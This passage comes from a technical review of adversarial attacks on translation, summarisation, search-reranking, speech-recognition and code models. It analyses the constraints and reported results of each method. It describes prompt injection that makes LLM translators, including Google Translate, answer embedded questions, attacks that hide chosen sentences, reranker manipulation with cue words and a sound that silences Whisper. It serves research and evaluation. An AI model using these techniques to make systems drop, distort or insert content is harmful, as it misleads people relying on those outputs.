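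The reported BLEU scores limit how often this could have happened. A 27-word translation with four extra words would score about 86 against the original. For "it's all fake" in French, the successful attacks averaged 96. Even if all the others matched perfectly, at most about 30% of the successful attacks could have contained the full hidden sentence. Most of the omissions therefore seem real, but the 92% success rate for this sentence is probably somewhat too high.

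A complete translation of the password sentence is too long to count as hidden, so the results for this sentence are more trustworthy. The attack hid it in 58% of cases on both French models and in 14% on the German one. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that longer sentences are harder to hide, and support this with an experiment that lengthens one sentence step by step, starting from "The main entrance". The conclusion is plausible, but the tolerance exaggerates the effect, since a complete translation of those three words could still count as hidden.

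### The limit that the algorithm doesn't check

The formula makes fluency a hard constraint, but the published algorithm never checks the limit $\beta$. In each round it moves the joining word's vector against the gradient, keeps the most fluent of the 20 nearest tokens, and translates the text. It stops once the result is within five edits, or after 100 rounds. If the perplexity limit is 100 ($\beta = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$) and the 20 candidates have perplexities between 180 and 400, none of them meets the constraint, but the algorithm still takes the one at 180 and reports a success if the sentence disappears. Because the algorithm uses fluency only to choose among the 20 nearest tokens, its success rates don't measure how often the attack works under a fluency limit.

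Adding the missing check would be simple, but it might not help much. Most of the perplexity comes from the two sentences the attacker can't change. In a text of 35 tokens, a joining word that is a thousand times less probable than a natural one adds $\ln 1000 / 35 \approx 0.2$ to the average loss, which raises the perplexity by only about 22%. A perplexity limit of 100 would mostly reject unusual pairs of sentences instead of unusual joining words. Limiting how much the joining word adds to the loss of a given pair would be better.

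The search could also be more thorough, since an attacker with only one free token can try the whole vocabulary. At a thousand translations per second, 60,000 tokens take one minute. This would show whether the 86% of failures on the German password sentence are due to the search or to the translator, which cannot be determined for most attacks on text.

NMT-Obfuscator needs the translator's gradients, and its success rates are all for open models. It includes one example against the commercial translator DeepL but gives no success rate for it.

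### Forced content in current translators

Translators built on large language models can follow instructions, so an attacker may not need to search for an adversarial input. In prompt injection, the text to be translated contains an instruction, which the model follows instead of translating. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) tests this on the systems in that year's WMT contest, using questions preceded by an instruction to answer them. A system should translate both the instruction and the question, so success is easy to define.

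With the simplest instruction, a language model acting as judge classified 46% of the outputs from general-purpose language models as answers, compared with 26% for language models specialised in translation and 14% for online translation services. The judge also classified 6% to 7% of outputs as answers without an attack, so a few points of each figure are probably noise. For systems with other designs, including encoder-decoder models, the figure was 22%, but many of them translated poorly even without an attack, so it is difficult to tell whether the older architecture gives any protection.

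Google Translate switched to Gemini models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, and had the same weakness two months later. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests on 7 February in which the service answered questions in its output. One question worked about half the time. The attack failed when the service translated out of English or when the instruction was reworded, and several readers couldn't reproduce it. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) found the effect only in the new Advanced mode, not in the Classic one. Readers of the LessWrong post suggested various models that might run the service, including the encoder-decoder T5Gemma,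 but nobody outside Google seems to know which one does.

A small model can fail this way without an attacker. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* found that legitimate instructions about the audience made a 4-billion-parameter translator more likely to use the wrong language or not translate at all, for instance by answering a question in the text. Such failures rose from 2.4–7.5% of outputs to 4.8–45.5%, depending on the language. They stayed below 0.6% for models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

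Optimised attacks on newer systems exist too. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that altered audio made speech translators output a chosen English meaning in 52 of 60 attempts. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) describes an attack on Baidu, Ali and Google Translate that lowered BLEU by up to 64%, though it was designed to spoil translations, not to insert or hide a given sentence.

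Violent output can occur without an attack. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that language models often invented content, some of it aggressive or racist, when translating from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages they handle very badly.

### Sentences that vanish without an attack

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the suffix dropper or NMT-Obfuscator on current translators. However, there is good evidence that these translators leave out text even without being attacked. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight language models translate a Chinese book in pieces of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Most got sharply worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, largely because they dropped or added sentences. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM summarised the text instead of translating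 it. Qwen2.5-72B was much more stable.

Stronger models also omit content. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) kept its test documents to about 2,000 words partly because leading proprietary models omit significant content from very long ones. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) checked translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and found that omission or truncation was the most common kind of major error. Grok 4.3 had 48 such cases, while GPT-5.5 had only nine major errors of any kind among the translations that differed most from the others.

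Somebody who wants to hide a sentence could therefore put it in a long document and hope the model leaves it out of the translation. They couldn't choose which sentence disappears, as they could with an optimised attack. Translating one sentence at a time prevents this. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of translation with language models, describes systems that do so to make sure nothing is left out.

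Automatic scores may not reveal a missing sentence. Wang and colleagues removed one or two sentences from translations and found that MetricX-24, a leading learned metric, was not very sensitive to the omissions. Their method matches each source sentence to its counterpart in the translation and reports those without one. It doesn't need a reference translation, so it could also check for hidden sentences after an attack. But when they deleted 10% of the translated sentences, only 5.8% of the matches showed a missing counterpart, so the method could easily miss a single hidden sentence.

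## Attacks without gradients and trained generators of adversarial text

Most of the attacks described so far use gradients from the translator or from a model that imitates it. An attacker without access to either can still try replacements and check the resulting translations. An attacker who wants thousands of adversarial inputs can also train a separate model to generate them. The content constraint is then applied as a test on each candidate or as a term in the training reward.

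### Changing the class of a translation

Sadrizadeh and colleagues designed ACT for an attacker who can only send text to the translator. The attack aims to change the class of the translation, for example from negative to positive, while the English keeps its original class. In one example, a review complains that a "startlingly unfunny comedy" never examines the notion that bombing buildings is the funniest thing in the world. ACT changed "thing" to "one", and the French translation then described a surprisingly fun comedy that explores the notion thoroughly.

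Of TextAttack's four parts, ACT keeps the constraints and replacements of an existing attack and changes the goal function and the search. The existing attack is either TextFooler or BAE, which uses a language model to suggest words that fit a gap. The attacker also supplies a classifier for the translations. Let $y$ be the original translation, $y'$ the new one, $z$ the original class and $w'_i$ the classifier's logit for class $i$ on $y'$. An attack succeeds if

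$$\mathrm{BLEU}(y, y') < 40 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{i \neq z} w'_i - w'_z > 2.$$

With two classes, a gap of 2 means that the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 88%.

To decide which words to replace first, ACT deletes each word in turn and measures how far the following score falls, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$S = w'_z + 3\,\mathrm{BLEU}(y, y')$$

Suppose the original translation has a logit of 3 for "negative", so its score is 6. Deleting one word lowers the logit to 1 but leaves BLEU at 0.9, for a score of 3.7. Deleting another lowers the logit only to 2 but lowers BLEU to 0.4, for a score of 3.2. ACT starts with the second word because deleting it changes the translation more, even though deleting the first lowers the logit more.

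The BLEU test and the second term of the score are meant to make the attack fool the translator, not just the classifier. A search that only had to change the label could stop at a correct translation that the classifier mislabels. For the same reason, Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured success with a second classifier that the attack never used. When the search only had to change the label, 28.12% of attacks on English-French film reviews also changed the second classifier's label, and the translations had a BLEU score of 58 against the originals. When the search also had to pass the BLEU test, the success rate was 40.23% and the BLEU score was 30.

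The main table compares ACT with three white-box attacks on Marian. Each cell gives the success rate for translation into French, then into German. SST-2 and MR contain film reviews in two classes, and AG's News contains news texts on four topics.

| Attack | SST-2 | MR | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 8.95% / 12.08% | 8.78% / 13.00% | 2.02% / 2.65% |
| Seq2Sick | 2.14% / 2.71% | 3.80% / 3.00% | not reported |
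| TransFool | 10.21% / 12.35% | 10.56% / 14.63% | 3.30% / 3.43% |
| ACT with TextFooler | 40.23% / 40.84% | 36.37% / 26.50% | 22.84% / 18.36% |
| ACT with BAE | 38.08% / 31.61% | 31.64% / 21.00% | 7.58% / 7.19% |

The three older attacks were not designed to change the class, so the table mainly shows that spoiling a translation seldom changes its class. Some of these attacks' successes may also be noise, since the second classifier mislabels about 9% of ordinary French translations of SST-2.

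ACT's own rates are probably too high, because the main experiments include no check that the altered English sentence keeps its class. According to an English classifier, only 72% of the altered SST-2 sentences kept theirs. In one example, ACT changed "it's nothing we haven't seen before" to "it's material we haven't seen before", which reverses the statement. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required the class to stay the same, success fell from 40.23% to 33.92%. Discarding 28% of the original successes would have left a success rate of about 29%, so the stricter search evidently found some valid attacks that the looser one missed.

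An attack can also pass the BLEU test fairly easily without causing a translation error. SST-2 sentences average 17 words, and ACT with TextFooler changes about 21% of them, or three to four words. Three well-separated word changes in a 17-word translation are enough to lower BLEU to about 41, even if the translator renders the new words correctly.

The published description of the human evaluation is too ambiguous to show how often the translator was at fault. French speakers labelled the sentiment of 80 translations from successful attacks and agreed in 71.3% of cases with the "ground-truth labels (in the dataset)". Those are the labels of the original reviews, so on a literal reading the sentiment changed in about 29% of the translations and the classifier was wrong about the rest. But Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that most translations have the sentiment the classifier predicted,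 so they may have meant agreement with the classifier, in which case the sentiment changed in about 71%.

### One or five queries to a commercial translator

ACT queries the translator for every candidate, which a commercial service might notice or charge for. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* describes an attack that sends only one or five altered versions of each text to Baidu, Ali or Google Translate. The attacker sees the translation but no probabilities, and also has 50 of the texts to be attacked and the service's output for them.

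The method was originally designed for classifiers whose set of labels can vary, and it treats a translation as another kind of label. It turns each of the 50 texts and its output into a vector, sorts the vectors into three clusters, and trains a small classifier to predict the cluster from the text. For each text under attack, it picks the furthest cluster and replaces words with synonyms that make that cluster more probable. It stops when the small classifier changes its prediction or when the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.94 or below.

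The attack can return text whose similarity is below that threshold, so the threshold is not a hard constraint. For example, if the similarity after one, two and three replacements is 0.97, 0.95 and 0.88, the attack returns the third version. In the translation experiments, average similarity was between 0.86 and 0.88, well below the threshold. The table gives the relative fall in BLEU.

| Service | French, one query | French, five queries | Chinese, one query | Chinese, five queries |
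|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Ali | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Baidu | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The highest similarity, 0.881, came on Ali's French translations with one query, where BLEU fell by 0.41. The largest drop in BLEU, 0.64, came with a similarity of 0.863. PROTES, an earlier black-box attack, also lowered BLEU by 0.64 on Ali's Chinese translations and by 0.68 on Baidu's, but with a similarity of only 0.669 and about 40 queries per text. The newer attack needs far fewer queries than PROTES, stays closer to the original text, and lowered BLEU more on Google's Chinese translations and all three services' French ones.

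It is unclear how much of the damage consists of translation errors. The small classifier learns what distinguishes three groups of texts, which has little to do with what the service translates badly. Pushing a text towards the most distant group favours replacements that change its subject or tone, and a correct translation would change too. A comparison with random synonym replacements would help, but the paper doesn't include one.

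### An agent that edits from left to right

In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to make the edits. They used actor-critic learning, in which one network, the actor, decides whether to replace each token, and a linked network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. Replacements come from up to 12 of the token's nearest neighbours in the translator's embedding space, so the attacker needs the translator's embeddings but not its gradients.

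The content constraint comes from a third network, the discriminator, which judges whether the altered source still matches the reference translation. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the discriminator has rejected every sentence in the batch} \\ 0.5\, r_s & \text{at any token before the last} \\ 0.5\, r_s + 10\, r_d & \text{at the last token} \end{cases}$$

where $r_s$ is the discriminator's probability for a match, or 0 if it rejects the sentence, and $r_d$ is the relative fall in BLEU. Both are averages over the batch. If $r_s$ is 0.6 throughout a 20-token sentence, passing the discriminator earns 6 in total, while cutting BLEU by a fifth earns 2. A rejected sentence earns nothing more, so damage that comes with an early rejection is worth little.

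The discriminator learns from the actor's edits, which serve as examples of bad matches, and the two networks are trained alternately until the discriminator can barely tell altered sentences from real ones. The discriminator therefore tests whether a sentence could be an ordinary source for the translation, which is related to but different from testing whether the edit kept the meaning.

Zou and colleagues compared the agent with Michel and colleagues' gradient search and with random noise that has no content constraint. People rated from 0 to 5 how well the altered sentences kept the original meaning. The results below are for Transformers.

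| Attack | BLEU, Chinese-English | Human rating | BLEU, English-German | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.06 | – | 29.05 | – |
| Trained agent | 35.48 | 3.79 | 19.29 | 3.79 |
| Gradient search, 20% of tokens | 35.52 | 3.88 | 18.29 | 3.69 |
| Gradient search, 40% of tokens | 28.18 | 2.90 | 10.03 | 3.33 |
| Random noise, 20% of tokens | 34.44 | 1.45 | 18.78 | 2.39 |

The agent is about as good as a gradient search that changes a fifth of the tokens. It works much faster once trained and needs no reference translations for the sentences it attacks. Training took about 30 hours on one graphics card. The random noise did similar damage but destroyed most of the meaning. In Chinese, the noise kept more of the original characters than the agent did, with a character-level BLEU of 0.892 against 0.807, so a limit on edits would have favoured the noise even though it preserved less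 meaning.

In a Chinese sentence about electing the seventh president of France's Fifth Republic, the agent replaced the characters for "fifth" and "seventh" with the digits 5 and 7, and swapped one counting word for an equivalent. In the resulting English translation, voters were electing "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic". The gradient search changed the Chinese sentence's meaning by reducing the number of candidates from 16 to 6 and replacing the president with a foreign minister, so a correct translation would also have changed.

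### Rewarding a language model for difficult text

The actor can only swap tokens. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite whole texts so that they become harder to translate. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, samples several rewrites of the same text and gives each a reward $r_i$. It then makes a rewrite more or less likely according to

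$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

so a rewrite only has to beat the others in its group.

The main part of the reward is five times the fall in estimated translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2. Two small encoder-decoder models translate the text into Italian, and CometKiwi, a metric that needs no reference translation, estimates the quality of each translation on a scale from 0 to 1. All the constraints are soft. The last column below shows the penalty for breaking each one divided by five, which is the additional fall in estimated quality that would offset it.

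| Constraint | How the reward scores it | Weight | Cost of breaking it | Fall in quality that offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | +0.5 if the cosine similarity is at least 0.70, otherwise −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Acceptable English | A classifier's judgment, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 | up to 1.0 | up to 0.20 |
| No grammar errors | $1 - 2\ln(1+e)$ for $e$ errors, at least −2 | 0.2 | 0.28 for the first error | 0.06 |
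| Similar length | −2 if under half or over twice the original length | 0.4 | at least 0.8 | at least 0.16 |

The trained model lowered the average quality estimate on the WMT25 test texts from 0.63 to 0.48, while the untrained model, given the same instructions, left it almost unchanged at 0.64. The model was trained on those texts, so WMT24, which it had not seen, is the better test. The estimate there fell from 0.74 to 0.54.

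Zogaj and colleagues did not remove the constraints one by one, but their experiments show the effect of a missing one. Their reward did not require different texts to get different rewrites, and after too much training the model gave nearly all of them the same one. For example, it rewrote a text about Guinness losing its cool as "high-five" repeated seven times. The two translators' average quality estimate was 0.57 for the original text, 0.50 for the rewrite from the version of the model they kept, and 0.27 for the repeated "high-five". The drop from 0.50 to 0.27 raises the reward by about 1.15, while losing the meaning lowers it by only 0.8. Zogaj and colleagues dealt with this by stopping the training early.

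Another version replaced the two translators with Sentinel, a model that predicts translation difficulty from the source text alone. The generator learned to write very long sentences, which Sentinel rated as difficult, but their translations scored slightly better than those of the original texts. In an early version, the similarity reward kept rising as the rewrite came closer to the original. The generator then made only tiny edits and collapsed sooner.

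Zogaj and colleagues say that preserving meaning was not an explicit objective, and nobody rated whether the rewrites preserved it. In one rewrite, an attempt to "flog poshness to the little people" became "slumming it with the common folk", which changes selling to people into mixing with them. Such changes in meaning don't inflate the results, because the metric compares each translation with the text it was translated from.

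German speakers also compared 50 of the rewrites with their translations by NLLB. On a scale from 1 to 100, they rated translation quality at 41.29, compared with 56.51 for translations of the original texts. Naturalness fell from 67.10 to 60.01 and grammar from 69.75 to 67.13, although both had improved on the automatic measures. The rewrites with the worst translations were not reliably the least fluent, so clumsy English probably isn't the main reason for the drop in translation quality.

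### Steering a beam search with estimated quality

The search by Kalikman and colleagues, which lowered xCOMET scores for current translators, also uses gradients from Sentinel, along with gradients from a grammar classifier. It never queries the translator. At each step it holds about 50 versions of a text, uses the gradients to suggest about 3,200 single-token replacements, and keeps the versions with the lowest total loss, plus 15 random ones to help it escape dead ends.

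The loss adds a penalty for unacceptable grammar to Sentinel's quality estimate. It also has a similarity term, but this compares each version with the average of the current versions rather than with the original text, so the whole set can drift away from the original meaning.

Kalikman and colleagues tried two ways to keep the text readable. The first allows only whole English words to replace whole words. The second allows word fragments, which produces nonsense, and then repairs it by minimising perplexity. In one example, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

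The whole-word version lowered the average xCOMET score from 0.93 to 0.86. Asking a language model to replace two words to make the text harder had the same effect. People rated the grammar of the language model's texts at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the search. Only the two-stage version lowered the score further, but people rated its grammar lowest.

Sentinel worked here even though it failed as a reward for Zogaj and colleagues. One likely reason is that this search replaces tokens in place, so it cannot exploit Sentinel by lengthening sentences.

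### Hard text and changes that should not matter

An attack that changes "helps" to "hepls" leaves the correct translation unchanged, so any new error suggests that the translator is brittle. Some texts are hard for any translator because they contain wordplay or specialist terms. A low score on such a text suggests limited ability, and a human translator might do no better. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction and deliberately aim for texts that are hard for any translator.

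In their method, a language model receives a text and its machine translation, rewrites the text to make it harder to translate, and repeats this for ten rounds. The method then selects the version whose translation scores worst on a quality metric. In one example, a student pilot's plan to practise "stalls and slow flight" became "stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes". "Attitude" here means the angle of the aircraft, and a translator who doesn't know about flying could easily get it wrong.

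Zouhar and colleagues had professionals translate texts that had been rewritten to defeat Gemini 2.5, to test whether the texts were inherently hard. The professionals' translations also scored worse on the rewritten texts than on the originals. Their scores fell by between about half and four fifths as much as Gemini's across the four sets of scores compared. More than half of the added difficulty therefore seems to lie in the texts. The rest may be specific to Gemini, or may come from selecting the versions on which Gemini had done worst.

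Tests on other translators also suggest a mixture. Rewrites aimed at Google Translate lowered its average score from 85.6 to 67.0 out of 100, while Gemini 2.0's score on the same texts fell from 89.9 to 83.2.

The model can also write texts from scratch. These were much harder to translate, but a language model rated their naturalness at only 30 out of 100 on average, compared with 83 for rewritten texts and 93 for the originals. Annotators marked some of the texts written from scratch as untranslatable.

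Neither Zogaj and colleagues nor Kalikman and colleagues had people translate their texts, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty is specific to machines. Some of the texts may have no correct translation. One of Kalikman and colleagues' altered texts says that certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes. NLLB translated this as saying that the methods are not helpful to them, which counts as an error, but a correct translation is hard to identify. In translating another text, NLLB left out a sentence about a woman laughing as she filmed, which is clearly wrong.

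### Changing an attribute that should not affect the answer

A large change to an input can leave the correct answer the same if the task doesn't depend on what changed. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to attack classifiers that judge whether a product review is positive or negative. Only the generator that wrote the adversarial reviews was an encoder-decoder model.

The generator first learns to copy reviews. It then learns to rewrite them for another product category, guided by a category classifier. Finally, it rewrites a given review for every other category, which gives nine versions if there are ten categories, and keeps the one on which the sentiment classifier does worst. The content constraint is the assumption that changing the product, for example from a knife to a phone case, doesn't change the review's sentiment.

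The published examples cast doubt on this assumption. In one, a negative book review contained the phrase "lacking in good directions". The version rewritten as a kitchen review says "covered in good directions", and the classifier labeled it positive. The paper counts this as an error, although the new phrase sounds like praise. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of whether the sentiment survived.

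This matters for their main result. They collected attacks that had fooled one classifier and tested them on two others. A retrained copy of the first classifier got only 49.3% right, and a classifier with a different architecture got 51.5%. Both got about 85% right on TextFooler's attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that their attacks transfer better between models than TextFooler's. But with two classes, one would also expect a score of about 50% if many of the reviews had changed sentiment or no longer had a clear one.

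The method would not apply directly to translation, because a translator has to reproduce the product as well as the opinion of it. It could at most work for a goal like ACT's, which depends only on the class of the translation.

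## How the constraints change in summarisation, search, speech and program code

The task of an encoder-decoder model determines what an attacker may change without changing the correct output. A translation model has to reproduce almost everything in its input, so an attack on one has to preserve almost everything. A summariser, by contrast, leaves out most of its input, a search model reduces a document to a single score, and a speech recogniser has to ignore everything in a recording except the words. A model that describes program code has to work out what the code does.

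### Summarisation

Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, tried to make summarisers leave out a chosen sentence. Their imagined attacker plants a fabricated story in several news outlets and wants to keep it out of the summaries that fact-checkers use. Summarisers tend to rely on the opening sentences of a text, so the attack edits the opening of the first article in a set. It changes words there that are distinctive of the text and also occur in the model's summary. The attack needs only the model's output.

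The study tested three encoder-decoder models, BART, T5 and Pegasus, and chatbots such as GPT-3.5 on sets of news articles. The table shows how often the opening sentences appeared in the summary.

| Edit to the opening | BART | T5 | Pegasus | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 82.6% | 82.7% | 92.7% |
| Letters deleted | 17.43% | 20.51% | 24.37% | 92.13% |
| Words deleted | 23.2% | 26.51% | 22.08% | 78.49% |
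| Words replaced with synonyms | 36.24% | 43.55% | 38.61% | 87.34% |
| Words respelled with lookalike letters | 16.33% | 17.73% | 18.2% | 36.6% |
| Sentence paraphrased | 13.77% | 26.55% | 24.53% | 83.5% |
| First article moved to the end | 10.92% | 9.24% | 14.56% | 21.73% |

Thota and Nilizadeh describe the edits as minimal, but some of them change the meaning. In one of their examples, "Anissa Weier is brought into court for a hearing last month", the synonym attack changes "hearing" to "listening", the word deletion removes "court", and the letter deletion turns the surname into "Weir", a different name. Thota and Nilizadeh report no human ratings of whether the altered sentences kept their meaning. The rows for paraphrases and lookalike letters are therefore the best evidence, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and a human reader will hardly notice a lookalike letter.

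The measure has a weakness too. It checks whether the altered sentence appears in the summary, so if a model corrected "Weir" to "Weier", a strict comparison might count the sentence as missing. But the summaries did change. BART's ROUGE-1 score, which measures a summary's word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 0.325 to 0.24 after paraphrasing and to 0.172 after letter deletion.

It is harder to say how many of the changes were errors, and the largest drops in the table are the weakest evidence of error. Unlike a translation, a summary has to omit sentences, and which ones it should keep depends on the rest of the text. Removing "court" makes a sentence less informative, so another sentence may deserve its place. If an edit changes a fact, as when *Seq2Sick* put "nordic detectives" into a news report, the summary should change too. Journalists usually put the most important news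 first, so a summariser may reasonably leave out a story that has been moved to the end.

One published example is more convincing. An article reports that residents of Samara, a host city of the football World Cup, were asked to shower in pairs to save water for visiting fans. After the attack replaced a letter in "save" with a lookalike, the summary mentioned only that the water company had increased supplies. The new summary is true, but there was no reason to drop the request to shower in pairs, because the article still reads the same to a person.

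### Search ranking

Many search systems first find about a thousand candidate documents with a fast method, then reorder them with a slower model. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on monoT5, an encoder-decoder model that does the reordering. monoT5 reads the query and the document in a fixed template that ends with a cue word, and the document's score is the probability that the decoder's next word is "true". The attacker adds a few words to the document, such as words from the template. The attacker needs to know the template, but not the query or the model's parameters.

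The table shows the average number of places a document rose or fell, for queries from a 2019 search competition. The control word is about as long as the cue word but doesn't occur in the template. Each figure is for one combination of position and number of repetitions, apparently the most effective of the fifteen that Parry and colleagues tried.

| Added word | Small model | Base model | Large model | 3-billion-parameter model |
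|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue word | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
| Control word | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |

The model seems to react more to the presence of certain words at the start of a document than to what they claim. Parry and colleagues had expected a document that calls itself relevant to get a higher score, but the control word also worked. In the base model, a phrase declaring the document irrelevant raised it by 47.4 places, compared with 31.1 for a phrase declaring it relevant.

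In a list of a thousand, a rise of 63.6 places may only take a document from 600th to 536th, which is still too low for most users to see. Documents already near the top moved less. Parry and colleagues also calculated a worst case, in which every irrelevant document is altered with the attack that works best for it. The quality of the top ten results then fell from 0.70 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. BM25, an older method that counts matching words, never scored a document higher for added words that were not in the query.

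For search, the input has to stay as useful as it was for each query. Adding words largely guarantees this, because the original text is still there and the new words add no information about the subject. The document's correct rank is therefore unchanged, and any rise is an error by the model. This error does harm when a document of little use displaces a better answer. In Parry and colleagues' example, the query asks how long fleas live, and the document says only that they live "a long time" and then advertises flea remedies.

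Stray words at the top of a page look like spam, so Parry and colleagues also had two language models work the words into a paraphrase or an introductory summary. This gained very little, at most 3.0 places on average for the base model. It also removes the guarantee that the facts are preserved, since a paraphrase can change them. In their example, "fleas" becomes "true fleas", which suggests a contrast with some other kind. They report no reader judgments of whether the altered documents were still accurate or readable.

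### Speech recognition

Attacks on speech recognisers usually add a faint sound to a recording, and the usual constraint limits how loud that sound may be. With $x$ for the recording and $\delta$ for the added sound, the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is

$$\mathrm{SNR}(\delta, x) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the added sound has a tenth of the recording's amplitude, and at 40 decibels a hundredth. According to *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), noise does not disturb comprehension at 20 decibels and becomes imperceptible at an estimated 30 to 40.

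Adding very faint sounds to speech can greatly increase a recogniser's errors. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) used gradients to construct such sounds against Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder recogniser. Sounds 40 decibels quieter than the speech raised the largest model's word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) from 1.6% to 34.1%. Random noise had to be as loud as the speech to have a similar effect (32.6%). The multilingual versions have a further weakness, because they identify the language before transcribing. Sounds 45 decibels quieter than the speech made the medium-sized model misidentify the language, which pushed its error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian.

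Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper write one particular sentence, which worked on 9 to 17 of 17 recordings, depending on the model. They state that an attack counts as successful only above 30 decibels. However, the successful attacks on the two largest multilingual models average 29.5 and 26.6 decibels in their table, so some of them were probably louder than the rule allows.

In speech, a limit on audibility is different from a rule about what is said, because an attacker can change the sound of a recording without changing the words. The two are hard to separate in text, where a reader can see every changed word. A truly inaudible change to a recording automatically satisfies the content rule, since the words are the same and the original transcript is still correct. A cough or some static, however, is easy to hear but usually leaves the words intact. An attacker who only has to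 preserve the words therefore has much more freedom than one whose changes must be inaudible.

The signal-to-noise ratio is also only a proxy for audibility. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, prefer it to a limit on the amplitude at each instant, because the ear responds to energy and speech can mask a fairly large change. But the ratio is an average over a stretch of sound, so noise that is inaudible under a loud vowel may be obvious in a pause. Their limit is 20 decibels, which allows ten times the amplitude of a 40-decibel limit, so their success rates are not comparable with those at 40. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) attacks an older type of recogniser and uses a model of human hearing to hide the changes. Listeners transcribed the results and rated their quality.

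An attack can also preserve the words by leaving the speech unaltered and adding a sound before it. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a single sound, 0.64 seconds long and quieter than normal speech, that makes Whisper stop before it writes anything, because the marker that ends a transcript becomes the most probable first token. They tested eight versions of Whisper, with one sound computed for each. On every version, the sound produced an empty transcript for more than 97% of test recordings, while a random sound of the same kind had no effect. The recordings that still produced some text were mostly long ones. The correct transcript stays the same because the speech is unaltered and the added sound contains no words. Raina and colleagues think the sound would resemble static, which listeners could hear even if it didn't make them suspicious.

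*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the best test of whether the attacked audio keeps the original words. The attack converts speech into vectors that represent its sounds, shifts these vectors by up to 10% of their overall size, and uses a neural network to turn the result back into audio. It raised Whisper-small's word error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%. Converting the speech to vectors and back without an adversarial shift gave a rate of only 6.6%, so the conversion itself adds few errors.

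Ten volunteers then compared the original and altered recordings and heard no difference in 86% of the pairs. They also transcribed the altered recordings, with a word error rate of 5.47%. Liao and colleagues don't say how accurately the volunteers transcribed the original recordings, but a rate this low means the attack left nearly all the words intelligible. The transcription test would work just as well for an attack that wasn't designed to be inaudible.

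### Program code

A code summariser reads the body of a function, a named block of code, and predicts the function's name or writes a short comment about it. Attacks on these models must usually leave the program's behaviour unchanged. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so a check after the attack can't always confirm this. The attacker can instead restrict the search to edits that cannot change behaviour.

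Renaming a local variable is the standard example. Let $P[v \to w]$ be the program $P$ with every occurrence of the local variable $v$ replaced by $w$. If $w$ does not already occur in $P$, then in ordinary code

$$P[v \to w](i) = P(i) \quad \text{for every input } i.$$

Renaming a variable consistently does not change what a program does, so nobody has to run the program to check. The same is true of adding dead code, which the program can never reach. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) uses both kinds of edit and points out that one renaming can change the input in many places, because a variable usually occurs more than once.

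Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, wrote such an attack as an optimisation problem. The altered program is

$$P' = (1 - z) \cdot P + z \cdot u, \qquad \textstyle\sum_i z_i \le k$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the attack changes site $i$ and 0 otherwise, $u$ contains the new tokens, and $k$ is the maximum number of sites the attack can change. A site can be a variable to rename or a place to insert a line. The attack temporarily allows values between 0 and 1, uses gradients to improve $z$ and $u$ in turn, and then samples a real program from the result.

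They tested it on an encoder-decoder model that predicts the names of Python functions, using only functions whose names the model had predicted correctly. The success rate, meaning the share of tokens in those names that the attack made wrong, was 30.25% with one site and 51.68% with five. Choosing the sites at random and optimising only the new tokens, as in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020), gave 19.87% and 37.50%. Choosing both the sites and the tokens at random gave zero. The search therefore matters much more here than in Ebrahimi and colleagues' untargeted attacks on translators, where random typos were almost as destructive as chosen ones.

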